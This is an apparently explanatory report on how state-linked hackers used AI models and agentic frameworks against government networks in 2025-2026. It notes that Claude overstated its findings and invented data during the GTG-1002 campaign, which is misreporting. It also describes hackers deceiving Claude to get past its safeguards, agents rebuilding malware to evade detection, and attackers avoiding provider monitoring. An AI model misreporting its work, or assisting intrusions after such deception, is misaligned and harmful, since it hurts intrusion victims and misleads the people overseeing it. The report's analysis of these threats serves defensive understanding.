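Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues from the history of the field that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports caution about when to publish a dangerous result but opposes slowing the research. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same point after The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to suspend their cryptography work, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). All three have an interest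 in the matter, since the companies want to continue their research and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

The argument is still a good one, because mathematical facts are the same everywhere. It supports the claim that rivals *will* find these weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that they already have. Nobody has shown that Chinese models trail in mathematics by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, but if they do, a Chinese laboratory could make the autumn's discoveries between about January and June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, so even they may have little time to spare.

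A rival state could acquire the capability sooner by stealing an unreleased model from a company whose security is at or below Level 3. The announcements may also help, since mathematicians who know that a weakness exists have more reason to look for it.

A rival's late discovery is also worse for encryption than for software. Once users install a fix for a software flaw, a rival that finds the flaw later cannot use it against them. But the NSA has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption does not protect what they have already copied. Even a rival that finds the shortcut late may be able to read secrets it recorded years before.

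### What each route would change

The table compares each route with late August 2026, when GLM-5.3's weights became public.

| Route | How much earlier a state could have had Mythos Preview's skill at exploits | Public evidence that a state took it |
|---|---|---|
| American models through false accounts | Nearly five months, but only through a Glasswing member's account; public models came with safeguards | Good evidence that Chinese companies and suspected state hackers used public models this way; none for Mythos Preview |
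| Distillation | No earlier, unless the state used the copy before its release | Strong evidence against companies; US agencies infer that the government knew |
| Theft of weights | Nearly five months or more | Reports of attempts against AI developers; none of a successful theft of a frontier model's weights |
| Unreleased Chinese models | Up to about two months for GLM-5.3; unknown for a secret state model | None; one company's untested claim in June |
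| Weaker models with skilled staff | No clear date; partial ability grew from about 2024 | Good evidence that Chinese hackers did this; none that the results equalled Mythos Preview's |

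## State hackers seen by the companies whose models they use

Most of the public evidence that state hackers use AI models comes from the companies that run those models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft ban accounts they link to foreign governments and publish reports on some cases. In the best-known case, from September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude to break into several organisations, including government agencies.

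### What a provider can see

A provider can see a user's registration details, times of use and everything the user sends to the model, including uploaded files. Hackers often reveal themselves through this information. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that overlapped with Chinese groups already known to security companies. Someone had reportedly used the email address behind one account to send phishing messages. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian group that asked its Gemini model for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

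AI companies can see what hackers ask their models much more easily than what hackers do with the answers. In late 2025 a Chinese group used Gemini to collect details about particular people, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see the group attack those people, and could report only that similar targets in Pakistan appeared in the group's campaign soon afterwards.

A provider also can't see how hackers use other companies' models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their plans with other models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to improve phishing software that it wanted to run on a DeepSeek model. If hackers run an open-weight model themselves, no AI company can see how they use it. According to ynet, Google found in 2026 that a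 Chinese espionage group had installed such models on cloud computers it had broken into, and so ran them on its victims' computing power.

A provider that sees the requests may still not know who sent them. Some hackers hide behind relay services. Others steal the keys that let a paying customer's software use a model, so their requests look like the customer's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely with stolen keys.

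Google can see more of these operations than a company that only sells models, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins and its researchers analyse malware. This means Google can find signs of AI in attacks that didn't involve Gemini.

### Research, translation and code in 2024

OpenAI published its first threat report, prepared with Microsoft, in February 2024. It covered five state-linked groups whose accounts OpenAI had closed. Two were from China, and one each was from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Chinese groups used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translating technical papers and correcting code. The Russian group researched satellite and radar technology, and the Iranian and North Korean groups drafted phishing material. OpenAI judged that its models gave these hackers little they could not already get from ordinary tools.

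OpenAI's view had changed little by October 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since 2024, some run by scammers and propagandists as well as hackers. It describes them as adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, without gaining new offensive abilities.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run programs. It spent ten days investigating, banning accounts, and notifying victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies,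 financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and indicated that these included government agencies, but did not name the victims or their countries.

The hackers built an agentic attack framework around Claude Code. It divided attacks into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and worked on many targets at once. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it about who they were and what the work was for.

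Once a person had chosen a target, Claude mapped the network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected and tested passwords, moved to other machines, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept records that let the hackers resume an attack days later. Anthropic saw signs that the group then passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs that security testers use.

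Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If each of the 30 targets was a separate campaign, they made fewer than 200 such decisions in all. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

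Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had to check every claimed result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such careful checking is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting only a few minutes, unless the hackers did much of it elsewhere.

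Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is less precise than it looks. It is based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. Anthropic could not see work that people did without Claude, such as building parts of the framework or checking results by hand, so it may have underestimated the human share. The estimate also measures the amount of work, not its importance. A person who picks the right target and rejects a false result may contribute a much larger share of the value than of the work.

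Several security researchers objected that Anthropic's report gave outsiders too little information to verify it. It contains no indicators of compromise (traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other organisations could look for in their own systems). It also does not include the evidence for blaming the Chinese state. The only data Anthropic published on the attack were its own figures, and on 14 November it corrected its statement that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

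Anthropic had told victims, authorities and industry partners about the campaign, so some outsiders may have been able to check the account privately. Its September 2026 report also partly addresses the objection by including indicators for several newer cases. The missing evidence is a good reason to be cautious about the attribution and the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a case in which hackers defeated its safeguards.

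OpenAI's "old playbooks" and Anthropic's "fundamental shift" also differ less than the wording suggests. GTG-1002 used familiar tools and methods, and according to Anthropic, the novelty lay in connecting them. The change was that a few people could run more of a familiar attack at once.

### Google's cases by country and stage

Google has published the most cases across different countries. These examples come from its November 2025 report and the February and May 2026 editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

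| Country | Stage | What a group used AI for | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Choosing targets | Collecting details about individuals, including in Pakistan | February 2026 |
| China | Finding flaws | Analysing flaws and planning tests against specific US targets | February 2026 |
| China | Inside a network | Learning to work in cloud systems it did not know | November 2025 |
| Russia | Building malware | Adding useless code to hide what the malware did | May 2026 |
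| Russia | Inside a network | Generating commands to gather documents from Ukrainian computers | November 2025 |
| Iran | Approaching targets | Finding email addresses, inventing reasons for contact, translating | February 2026 |
| Iran | Building malware | Researching custom tools to replace public ones | November 2025 |
| North Korea | Approaching targets | Profiling defence companies and their jobs in order to pose as recruiters | February 2026 |
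| North Korea | Finding flaws | Sending thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits | May 2026 |

A model's maker may know little about how hackers use it. The Russian malware that generated its own commands used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the American hosting site Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys. Google called the malware the first it had seen query a language model in live operations.

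Most of these uses helped people with work they already did. In February 2026 Google wrote that it had seen no state group make a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. By May it had found a suspected Chinese group using agentic tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. It had also found the first zero-day exploit it believed had been developed with AI, though criminals rather than a state were behind it.

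### The reports of autumn 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The largest espionage case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies and embassies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

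AI agents in this operation checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. A person still made each targeting decision. Defenders have traditionally relied on each new detection forcing hackers to spend time on new tools.

A report Microsoft had published in July supports part of this account. It describes how the operator reached targets through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's security researchers could see that attack from the victims' side, whereas Anthropic could see the operator's requests.

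The other case matters more for the supply of exploits, which limited the Chinese contractor QTFY. Anthropic found a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who had Claude search for unknown flaws around the clock. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. In one month, one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab.

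The group targeted roughly 50 organisations and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not attribute it to the Chinese government. It also says the group directed its hands-on intrusions only at victims inside China, which is hard to reconcile with the theft from the foreign agency. Anthropic describes the dozen only as "possible" and does not state how many proved usable. Still, the case is evidence that a small team of students could do some of the work that once took a network of experienced hackers. They used public Claude models, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

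Google's September report described two more Chinese espionage groups. One tried to build an automated attack framework with Gemini, but Google disabled its accounts and did not see the framework used. The other switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and phishing messages. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attacks in the wild. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) adds that a third Chinese group used models for tasks ranging from researching targets to solving problems during an intrusion.

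This does not contradict Anthropic's account of 2025, because GTG-1002 still needed human approval at several points. Google's assessment also changed within ten weeks, with its 16 November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, hackers were using models to turn software updates into exploits before users had installed them. Google linked one framework that did this autonomously to attacks on French websites, mostly in media, entertainment and education. The newspaper's account does not connect that framework to a state. In the report's North Korean case, suspected state hackers instead tampered with the settings of victims' own copies of Claude Code so that starting the program downloaded malware.

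OpenAI and Microsoft have added less on government break-ins. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) repeats that hackers and propagandists may use different models at different points. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write and manage social media posts criticising the United States, an influence operation rather than an intrusion. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2026 concluded that AI had given attackers an advantage over defenders in speed and scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

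### Whether automation suits spies

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expected AI to help small criminal groups more than state hackers on average. In CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*, he argued that espionage groups may have little use for the speed and scale of AI agents if these make an operation easier to detect.

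The reasoning fits the different goals of criminal and state hackers. A criminal who steals passwords from thousands of companies in an afternoon has succeeded even if most of them notice the next day. A spy inside a ministry wants to stay undetected for years. Some of the fastest cases are criminal, such as a 2026 campaign in which an AI framework planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords and access keys in under six hours.

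The argument is weaker for work outside the intrusion itself. The Russian operator used AI to make malware harder to detect, and the Changsha group searched for flaws on its own copies of the products, where no victim could detect the search. GTG-1002 did run a noisy operation, and Anthropic caught it partly because of its sustained, heavy use of Claude. A group that ran its own model would not expose that activity to an outside company, although victims might still detect what it did in their networks.

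### How far to trust the publishers

All four companies sell AI models, security products or both, so they benefit when customers believe that AI attacks are growing and that only AI can stop them. Anthropic ended its November 2025 report by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also make it crucial for defence. Google announced its November 2026 findings alongside its own AI defence product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

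The companies also have a reason to play cases down, because each one shows that hackers got useful work out of their models. This incentive may explain why the reports dwell on bans and improved safeguards, and it makes the companies' admissions more credible than their reassurances. Anthropic was acting against its own interest when it reported that Claude helped somebody steal government records. Its report of no malicious hacking with Mythos is weaker evidence, partly because the company can report only the misuse it detects.

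The selection of cases is a bigger problem than exaggeration. Anthropic wrote that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it had found. Such cases can show what is possible, but not how common it is or whether China uses AI more than Russia does. Chinese groups may appear so often partly because they use American models more, or hide it less well, than other groups do.

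Counts of banned accounts have a similar weakness. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts. About 67 per cent used AI to write malware and 6.5 per cent used it to move through networks they had already broken into, while use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. The firm reads the fall as a sign that hackers had moved on to more serious uses, but they might equally have switched to a free model for phishing. The firm also warns that skilled hackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

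The same doubt would apply if American companies began to report fewer Chinese state hackers. The safeguards might be working, or the hackers might have switched to GLM-5.3, which they can run without anyone watching. Before August 2026, switching would have meant using a model much worse at writing exploits, so staying with American models made more sense. Investigators would need evidence from victims' networks or the attackers' own servers to tell which had happened.

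## Attacks on government networks traced to AI agents

In 2026 investigators began to find evidence of what hackers did with AI models' answers, which AI companies' reports mostly lack. The evidence came from attackers' servers and victims' logs. Between June and December investigators described AI agents attacking government networks in Asia and the United States, as well as companies with access to many other organisations' systems. In every case where investigators have explained how the agents got in, the agents used stolen credentials or familiar kinds of flaw. The best-known case, a set of breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, has the least public evidence.

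### June: a server left open in Hong Kong

Hunt.io, a security company that searches the internet for hackers' servers, was tracing the TencShell malware in June 2026 when it found 13 linked servers in Hong Kong. The operators had left a folder on one of them open to any visitor. It held 2,431 files, including source code stolen from victims, attack scripts, fake login pages and hundreds of files of AI output.

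According to Hunt.io's report *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), Claude Code carried out the tasks, while DeepSeek-v4-pro planned attacks, wrote scripts and made decisions. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and can connect to other companies' models, so no Claude model may have taken part. In that case, Anthropic would have had no requests to monitor.

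The attackers scanned more than 5,890 government addresses in ten countries, and Hunt.io confirmed two government break-ins. They took the names, national identity numbers and job titles of government employees from a Thai government system. They also took source code and database passwords from an Afghan government application, which gave them access to citizens' complaints. Hunt.io's summary also mentions government systems in Taiwan, but the only Taiwanese victims in its detailed account are a chemical manufacturer and a telecommunications equipment maker. In the United States, the attackers only scanned two NASA addresses and built unfinished copies of websites belonging to the D.C. Council and a Pennsylvania county.

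People still ran much of the operation. The files had no consistent naming system, which led Hunt.io to think that several operators had worked independently rather than relying on one automated process.

Hunt.io judged that the hackers were probably based in China, because they wrote their notes in Simplified Chinese, used servers in Hong Kong and chose targets that would interest Chinese intelligence. It did not name a group or blame the Chinese government. The same servers supported attacks on financial companies in Europe, Australia and Asia. Those attacks would fit a contractor with several customers, or hackers who wanted money, at least as well as an intelligence service. In September Hunt.io described a separate campaign in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The targets included an Indonesian ministry and the historical archives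 of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party.

### July: four days of attacks on Taiwan's government

Dream, an Israeli company that builds AI systems for governments, also obtained attackers' working files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes an archive of roughly 1,400 files, which Dream took to be the attackers' whole workspace. The attackers built their framework on two open-source agent programs, and it ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or method.

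The agents attacked in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July, starting from a single government portal. They mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026). The operation then moved on to the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, technology suppliers and a government email system. Tenable writes that the attackers reached all of them, while Lee writes only that they turned towards the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Neither describes any theft from these organisations.

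Dream could not tell which model the attackers used. According to Lee, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers used AI agents in an intrusion against government agencies, but it named no culprit and reported no disruption. The ministry's confirmation matters because Dream has a commercial interest in governments' fear of AI attacks, but it does not cover Dream's detailed figures.

The attack was probably neither the first of its kind nor fully autonomous, despite SecureWorld's headline. Lee's term, near-autonomous, is more accurate because somebody had to build the framework and choose the target. Agents had also helped to break into government systems before. The security company Trend Micro (2026) reports that a hacker group used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

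The evidence for a Chinese state role is thin. Outside experts suspect an operator in China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this. According to TechRadar (2026), the case involved a form of written Chinese widely used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. People in mainland China mostly write simplified characters, so the language is weak evidence against Beijing. However, a mainland hacker attacking Taiwan might well use the local script.

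### August: TeamT5's count of Chinese attacks

On 24 August Bloomberg reported findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that studies hacking groups. State-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups used DeepSeek's and other open-source models for reconnaissance and exploit code. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek as fairly powerful and weakly safeguarded.

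TeamT5 is more confident of state involvement than Hunt.io or Dream, because it was following groups it already considered state-affiliated. It is otherwise less specific, and the published accounts give no totals, give no starting date for the comparison and do not describe any stolen data. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* notes that the researchers could not always identify the model.

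The doubling came after the groups adopted AI, but that does not prove AI caused it. The groups could have hired more people or received new orders. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted twice as many attempts in 2024 as in 2023, before capable agents existed, so attacks can double for other reasons. Still, Hunt.io's files show hackers giving routine work to cheap models, which is a plausible way to run more attacks with the same staff.

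### ARTEX, from a testing tool to a common weapon

ARTEX is an offensive security framework that uses AI agents. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, with the stated purpose of authorised security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), the user sets a target and a goal, a model breaks the goal into objectives, and planning and working agents pursue them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user can connect almost any model.

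The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, condemned its misuse and denied taking part in any attack. Other people already had copies, and in late November the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company that claims ownership of ARTEX, sells a paid version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

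Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with a publicly accessible ARTEX control panel. About 650 had identical set-ups in two blocks of addresses, leaving about 815 that looked distinct. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers. Only 155 of the 1,465 also ran something else that Censys classes as a threat.

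On 13 November, the FBI warned that a variety of hackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in government, finance, defence, energy and other sectors. It said some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access (the power to change other people's accounts and settings) in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the FBI found Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX systems controlled by attackers, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable enough, cheap and weakly safeguarded. ARTEX also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

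#### The ConnectWise compromise

The best-documented ARTEX attack began with ConnectWise, an American company whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. On 21 October Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it has tracked since 2021 and describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group's targets from September included government and military organisations, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*. ConnectWise, relying partly on Microsoft's intelligence, agreed that a Chinese state-aligned group appeared to be responsible.

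Accounts of the attack's size differ. The FBI wrote that the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, the group attempted to sign in to that many and most of its targeting failed. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers in almost 1,000 tenants by 17 October and successful sign-ins in more than 300. The attackers therefore probably got into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft did not state how many, or how many were government bodies, and a successful sign-in does not mean the attackers copied anything.

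It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group's automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. The group got in with stolen credentials for ConnectWise's own applications, which customers had already authorised. Nobody has explained how the group stole them. Huntress thought the sweep through customers' tenants, in sorted order and a few seconds apart, looked like a script working through a list, which an ordinary script could have done without AI. Microsoft credits ARTEX with speeding up the scanning, the password guessing and the abuse of the applications' permissions.

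#### Foreign ministries among 200 targets

The security company CrowdStrike found a second Chinese-linked group, which it calls Vapor Panda, using ARTEX from 17 October. In less than a fortnight the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, American defence firms and think tanks. *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* (iTnews) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. The two figures may count different things, since an attacker can get into a system and do nothing further there.

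A person directed the agents throughout, in Mandarin. The agents ran mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Reading that much would cost about $17 at the rate AISI calculated for running DeepSeek V4 Pro in its simulated network, though the group may have used a different DeepSeek model. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, put the cost of large ARTEX attacks at a few hundred dollars. Governments could easily afford either amount, and so could most criminals.

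#### CISA's alert

On 30 November CISA confirmed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA saw these incidents itself and has no AI product to sell, so this is the most reliable evidence that agents are attacking American government networks. But the alert names no victim, country or model, and an "incident" need not be a successful break-in. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

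### The breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture

Three federal breaches became public in the second half of November. The first two were a hack of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, missing persons and criminal records, and an intrusion at the Department of Agriculture. President Trump appeared to confirm the FBI hack. The Department of Agriculture took several applications offline, and the affected systems included a tool for paying farmers, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*. On 24 November, The New York Times reported that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had found an intruder in a system for analysing public information. Volz, Pager and Barnes write in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that information at other agencies was probably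 exposed too.

That intelligence system was unclassified and, unlike most classified networks, connected to the internet, because analysts need outside websites to study public information, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). Little can therefore be inferred from the breach about whether a foreign model could repeat what Mythos did on classified systems. The breach could still be damaging. Ben Bernstein of Huntress said that a record of analysts' searches would show a rival what American intelligence cares about and where its blind spots are, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. No official has disclosed whether the intruder saw any such record.

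On 4 December The New York Times, citing unnamed American officials and cybersecurity experts, reported that hackers linked to China were most likely behind all three breaches and had used ARTEX. The sources' confidence varied by breach. According to a Greek summary of the report by Dnews, officials had become more confident about the intelligence system, while "some" officials and experts said the other two breaches also looked like the work of China-linked hackers. Sources had earlier told CNN that the CIA and FBI breaches did not appear related. Both accounts could be right, since Microsoft has found at least four Chinese groups using ARTEX.

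The officials based their view on the hours the hackers worked and the networks they chose, LB.ua's *NYT* (2026) reports. The use of ARTEX was another early clue. Each clue is weak evidence on its own, because China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia, many governments would like to read the CIA's research, and anyone can download ARTEX. The combination is more persuasive, and the officials may have secret evidence. But "linked to China" does not mean that the Chinese government ordered the attacks.

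China denied involvement. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told reporters that China opposes hacking and the use of cybersecurity issues to "smear" it, according to The Straits Times. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* reports that none of the affected agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible by the evening of 4 December. Officials also had not established how serious the breaches were, whether the hackers got particularly sensitive information, or whether this was more than the opportunistic probing common in earlier Chinese campaigns. No published account identifies the model the agents used.

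### Known flaws and the fear of new ones

CISA concluded that agentic frameworks do not change the methods hackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. They let hackers work faster and on more targets. Microsoft and Google's threat researchers reached the same view from their own investigations. The cases with published details mostly support it:

| Case | Model | How the attackers got in | Who blames whom |
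|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, June | DeepSeek-v4-pro, with Claude Code | Familiar website flaws; access keys left in public files | Hunt.io: hackers probably based in China |
| Taiwan's government, July | Unknown | Familiar login and interface failures | Outside experts suspect a China-based operator |
| TeamT5's groups, August | DeepSeek and other open models | Not described | TeamT5: Chinese state-affiliated groups |
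| ConnectWise, October | Not stated | Stolen application credentials | Microsoft: Chinese state-aligned group |
| Foreign ministries and others, October | Mainly DeepSeek | Not described | CrowdStrike: China-linked group |
| CIA, FBI and Agriculture, autumn | Unknown | Not disclosed | Unnamed officials: most likely China-linked hackers |

None of these accounts describes an agent entering a government network through a zero-day. The contractor QTFY used zero-days to enter five American research and health bodies in September 2024, apparently with little or no help from AI. On the public record, then, people with good exploits carried out the most technically impressive intrusions into American agencies.

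Old flaws are still dangerous when attackers can look for them everywhere. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled hackers used to be so scarce that they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to automatic scanners. Agents have time to study an obscure organisation's forgotten websites and home-made programs, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Governments have many of those, so a state government or small agency that was never worth a skilled hacker's time may now be worth attacking with an agent.

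There is also some evidence of new exploits. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers used another framework, Cairn, while breaching several universities in Asia and may have discovered a zero-day with it. The framework that Google found on an exposed server and linked to attacks on French websites worked backwards from security updates to the flaws they had fixed. Those flaws were new to attackers but already known to the software's makers. The framework's operators, who left comments in Russian, had connected it to several frontier models and others that ran locally.

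Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The rise is consistent with AI producing new exploits, but one month's count can't establish the cause. Defenders have also become better at finding flaws, and by searching more they can uncover exploits that would once have gone unnoticed. Much of the AI-written exploit code in circulation is useless. After the makers of PHP released fixes for two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of nonworking exploits appeared online, and security teams had to check each one.

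The cases are a poor guide to the most that a state could do. The attackers mostly used cheap DeepSeek models, perhaps because known flaws were enough, and these models are much weaker than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. Investigators are also more likely to catch conspicuous attacks through known flaws than stealthy ones through unknown flaws. Hunt.io and Dream both got their evidence from files that the attackers had failed to protect, so a careful intelligence service with a better model might leave no comparable evidence.

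### Speed against stealth

Microsoft found that ARTEX does nothing by default to hide its activity, and that its bursts of requests and quick retries stand out in a network's records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says agentic frameworks generally trade stealth for speed, since they interact with almost everything they find. In the ConnectWise campaign, Microsoft's systems locked out almost 98 per cent of the password guessing.

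A federal agency that detects an attack early can still lose data if nobody acts in time. In one case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a protected store in five minutes. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that many organisations' response teams are built to handle one incident at a time but now face attacks on several sites at once.

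The ConnectWise case complicates John Hultquist's argument that noisy automation suits criminals better than spies. After getting in, the attackers changed applications' credentials so they could return even if ConnectWise cancelled the stolen ones, and in one tenant they added credentials valid until 2028. A spy can use a fast, noisy entry to create a quiet way back, which may still work if the victim notices the entry but misses one of the changes. If hundreds of organisations have to search for such changes at the same time, some will probably miss one.

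Agents may also become harder to detect. Google said in November that it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, between February and May 2027, along with better stealth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google's one example in November involved finding and exploiting website flaws without human help, a narrower task than a whole espionage operation. Google researcher Rohit Nambiar told iTnews that there was still no evidence of hacking without any human involvement.

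### Counting the breaches of autumn 2026

The Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture departments, the federal courts, the FBI and the spy agencies all disclosed breaches within a few weeks, according to Greig. Incident response firms told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. The public evidence does not support adding these figures to CISA's "numerous incidents" and blaming AI for all of them.

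The only breaches reportedly linked to ARTEX are the three in the New York Times report, and the link comes from unnamed officials. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's 13 November notice did not connect ARTEX to those breaches. Press coverage of the Justice Department breach concerned Qilin, a ransomware gang. Such gangs, which lock victims' data and demand payment, were breaking into government bodies long before AI agents existed, though some now use agents too.

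Some of the alarming events were apparently not attacks. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that recent outages, including a nationwide halt to flights and the failure of the NSA's internal network, were unrelated to one another and came from maintenance and technical changes. Clayton has a political interest in reassuring the public, and nobody outside the government can check the claim about the NSA, but no public evidence contradicts it.

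Attacks by agents may also be undercounted. ARTEX leaves recognisable traces, but attackers can alter some of them, and a victim that finds a stolen password in use may never learn whether a person or an agent was using it. CISA is best placed to distinguish these cases. Until it publishes numbers, the evidence supports only the claim that agents have attacked several federal agencies, with unknown success, during an autumn when many agencies were breached for various reasons.

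### Spies and criminals with the same tools

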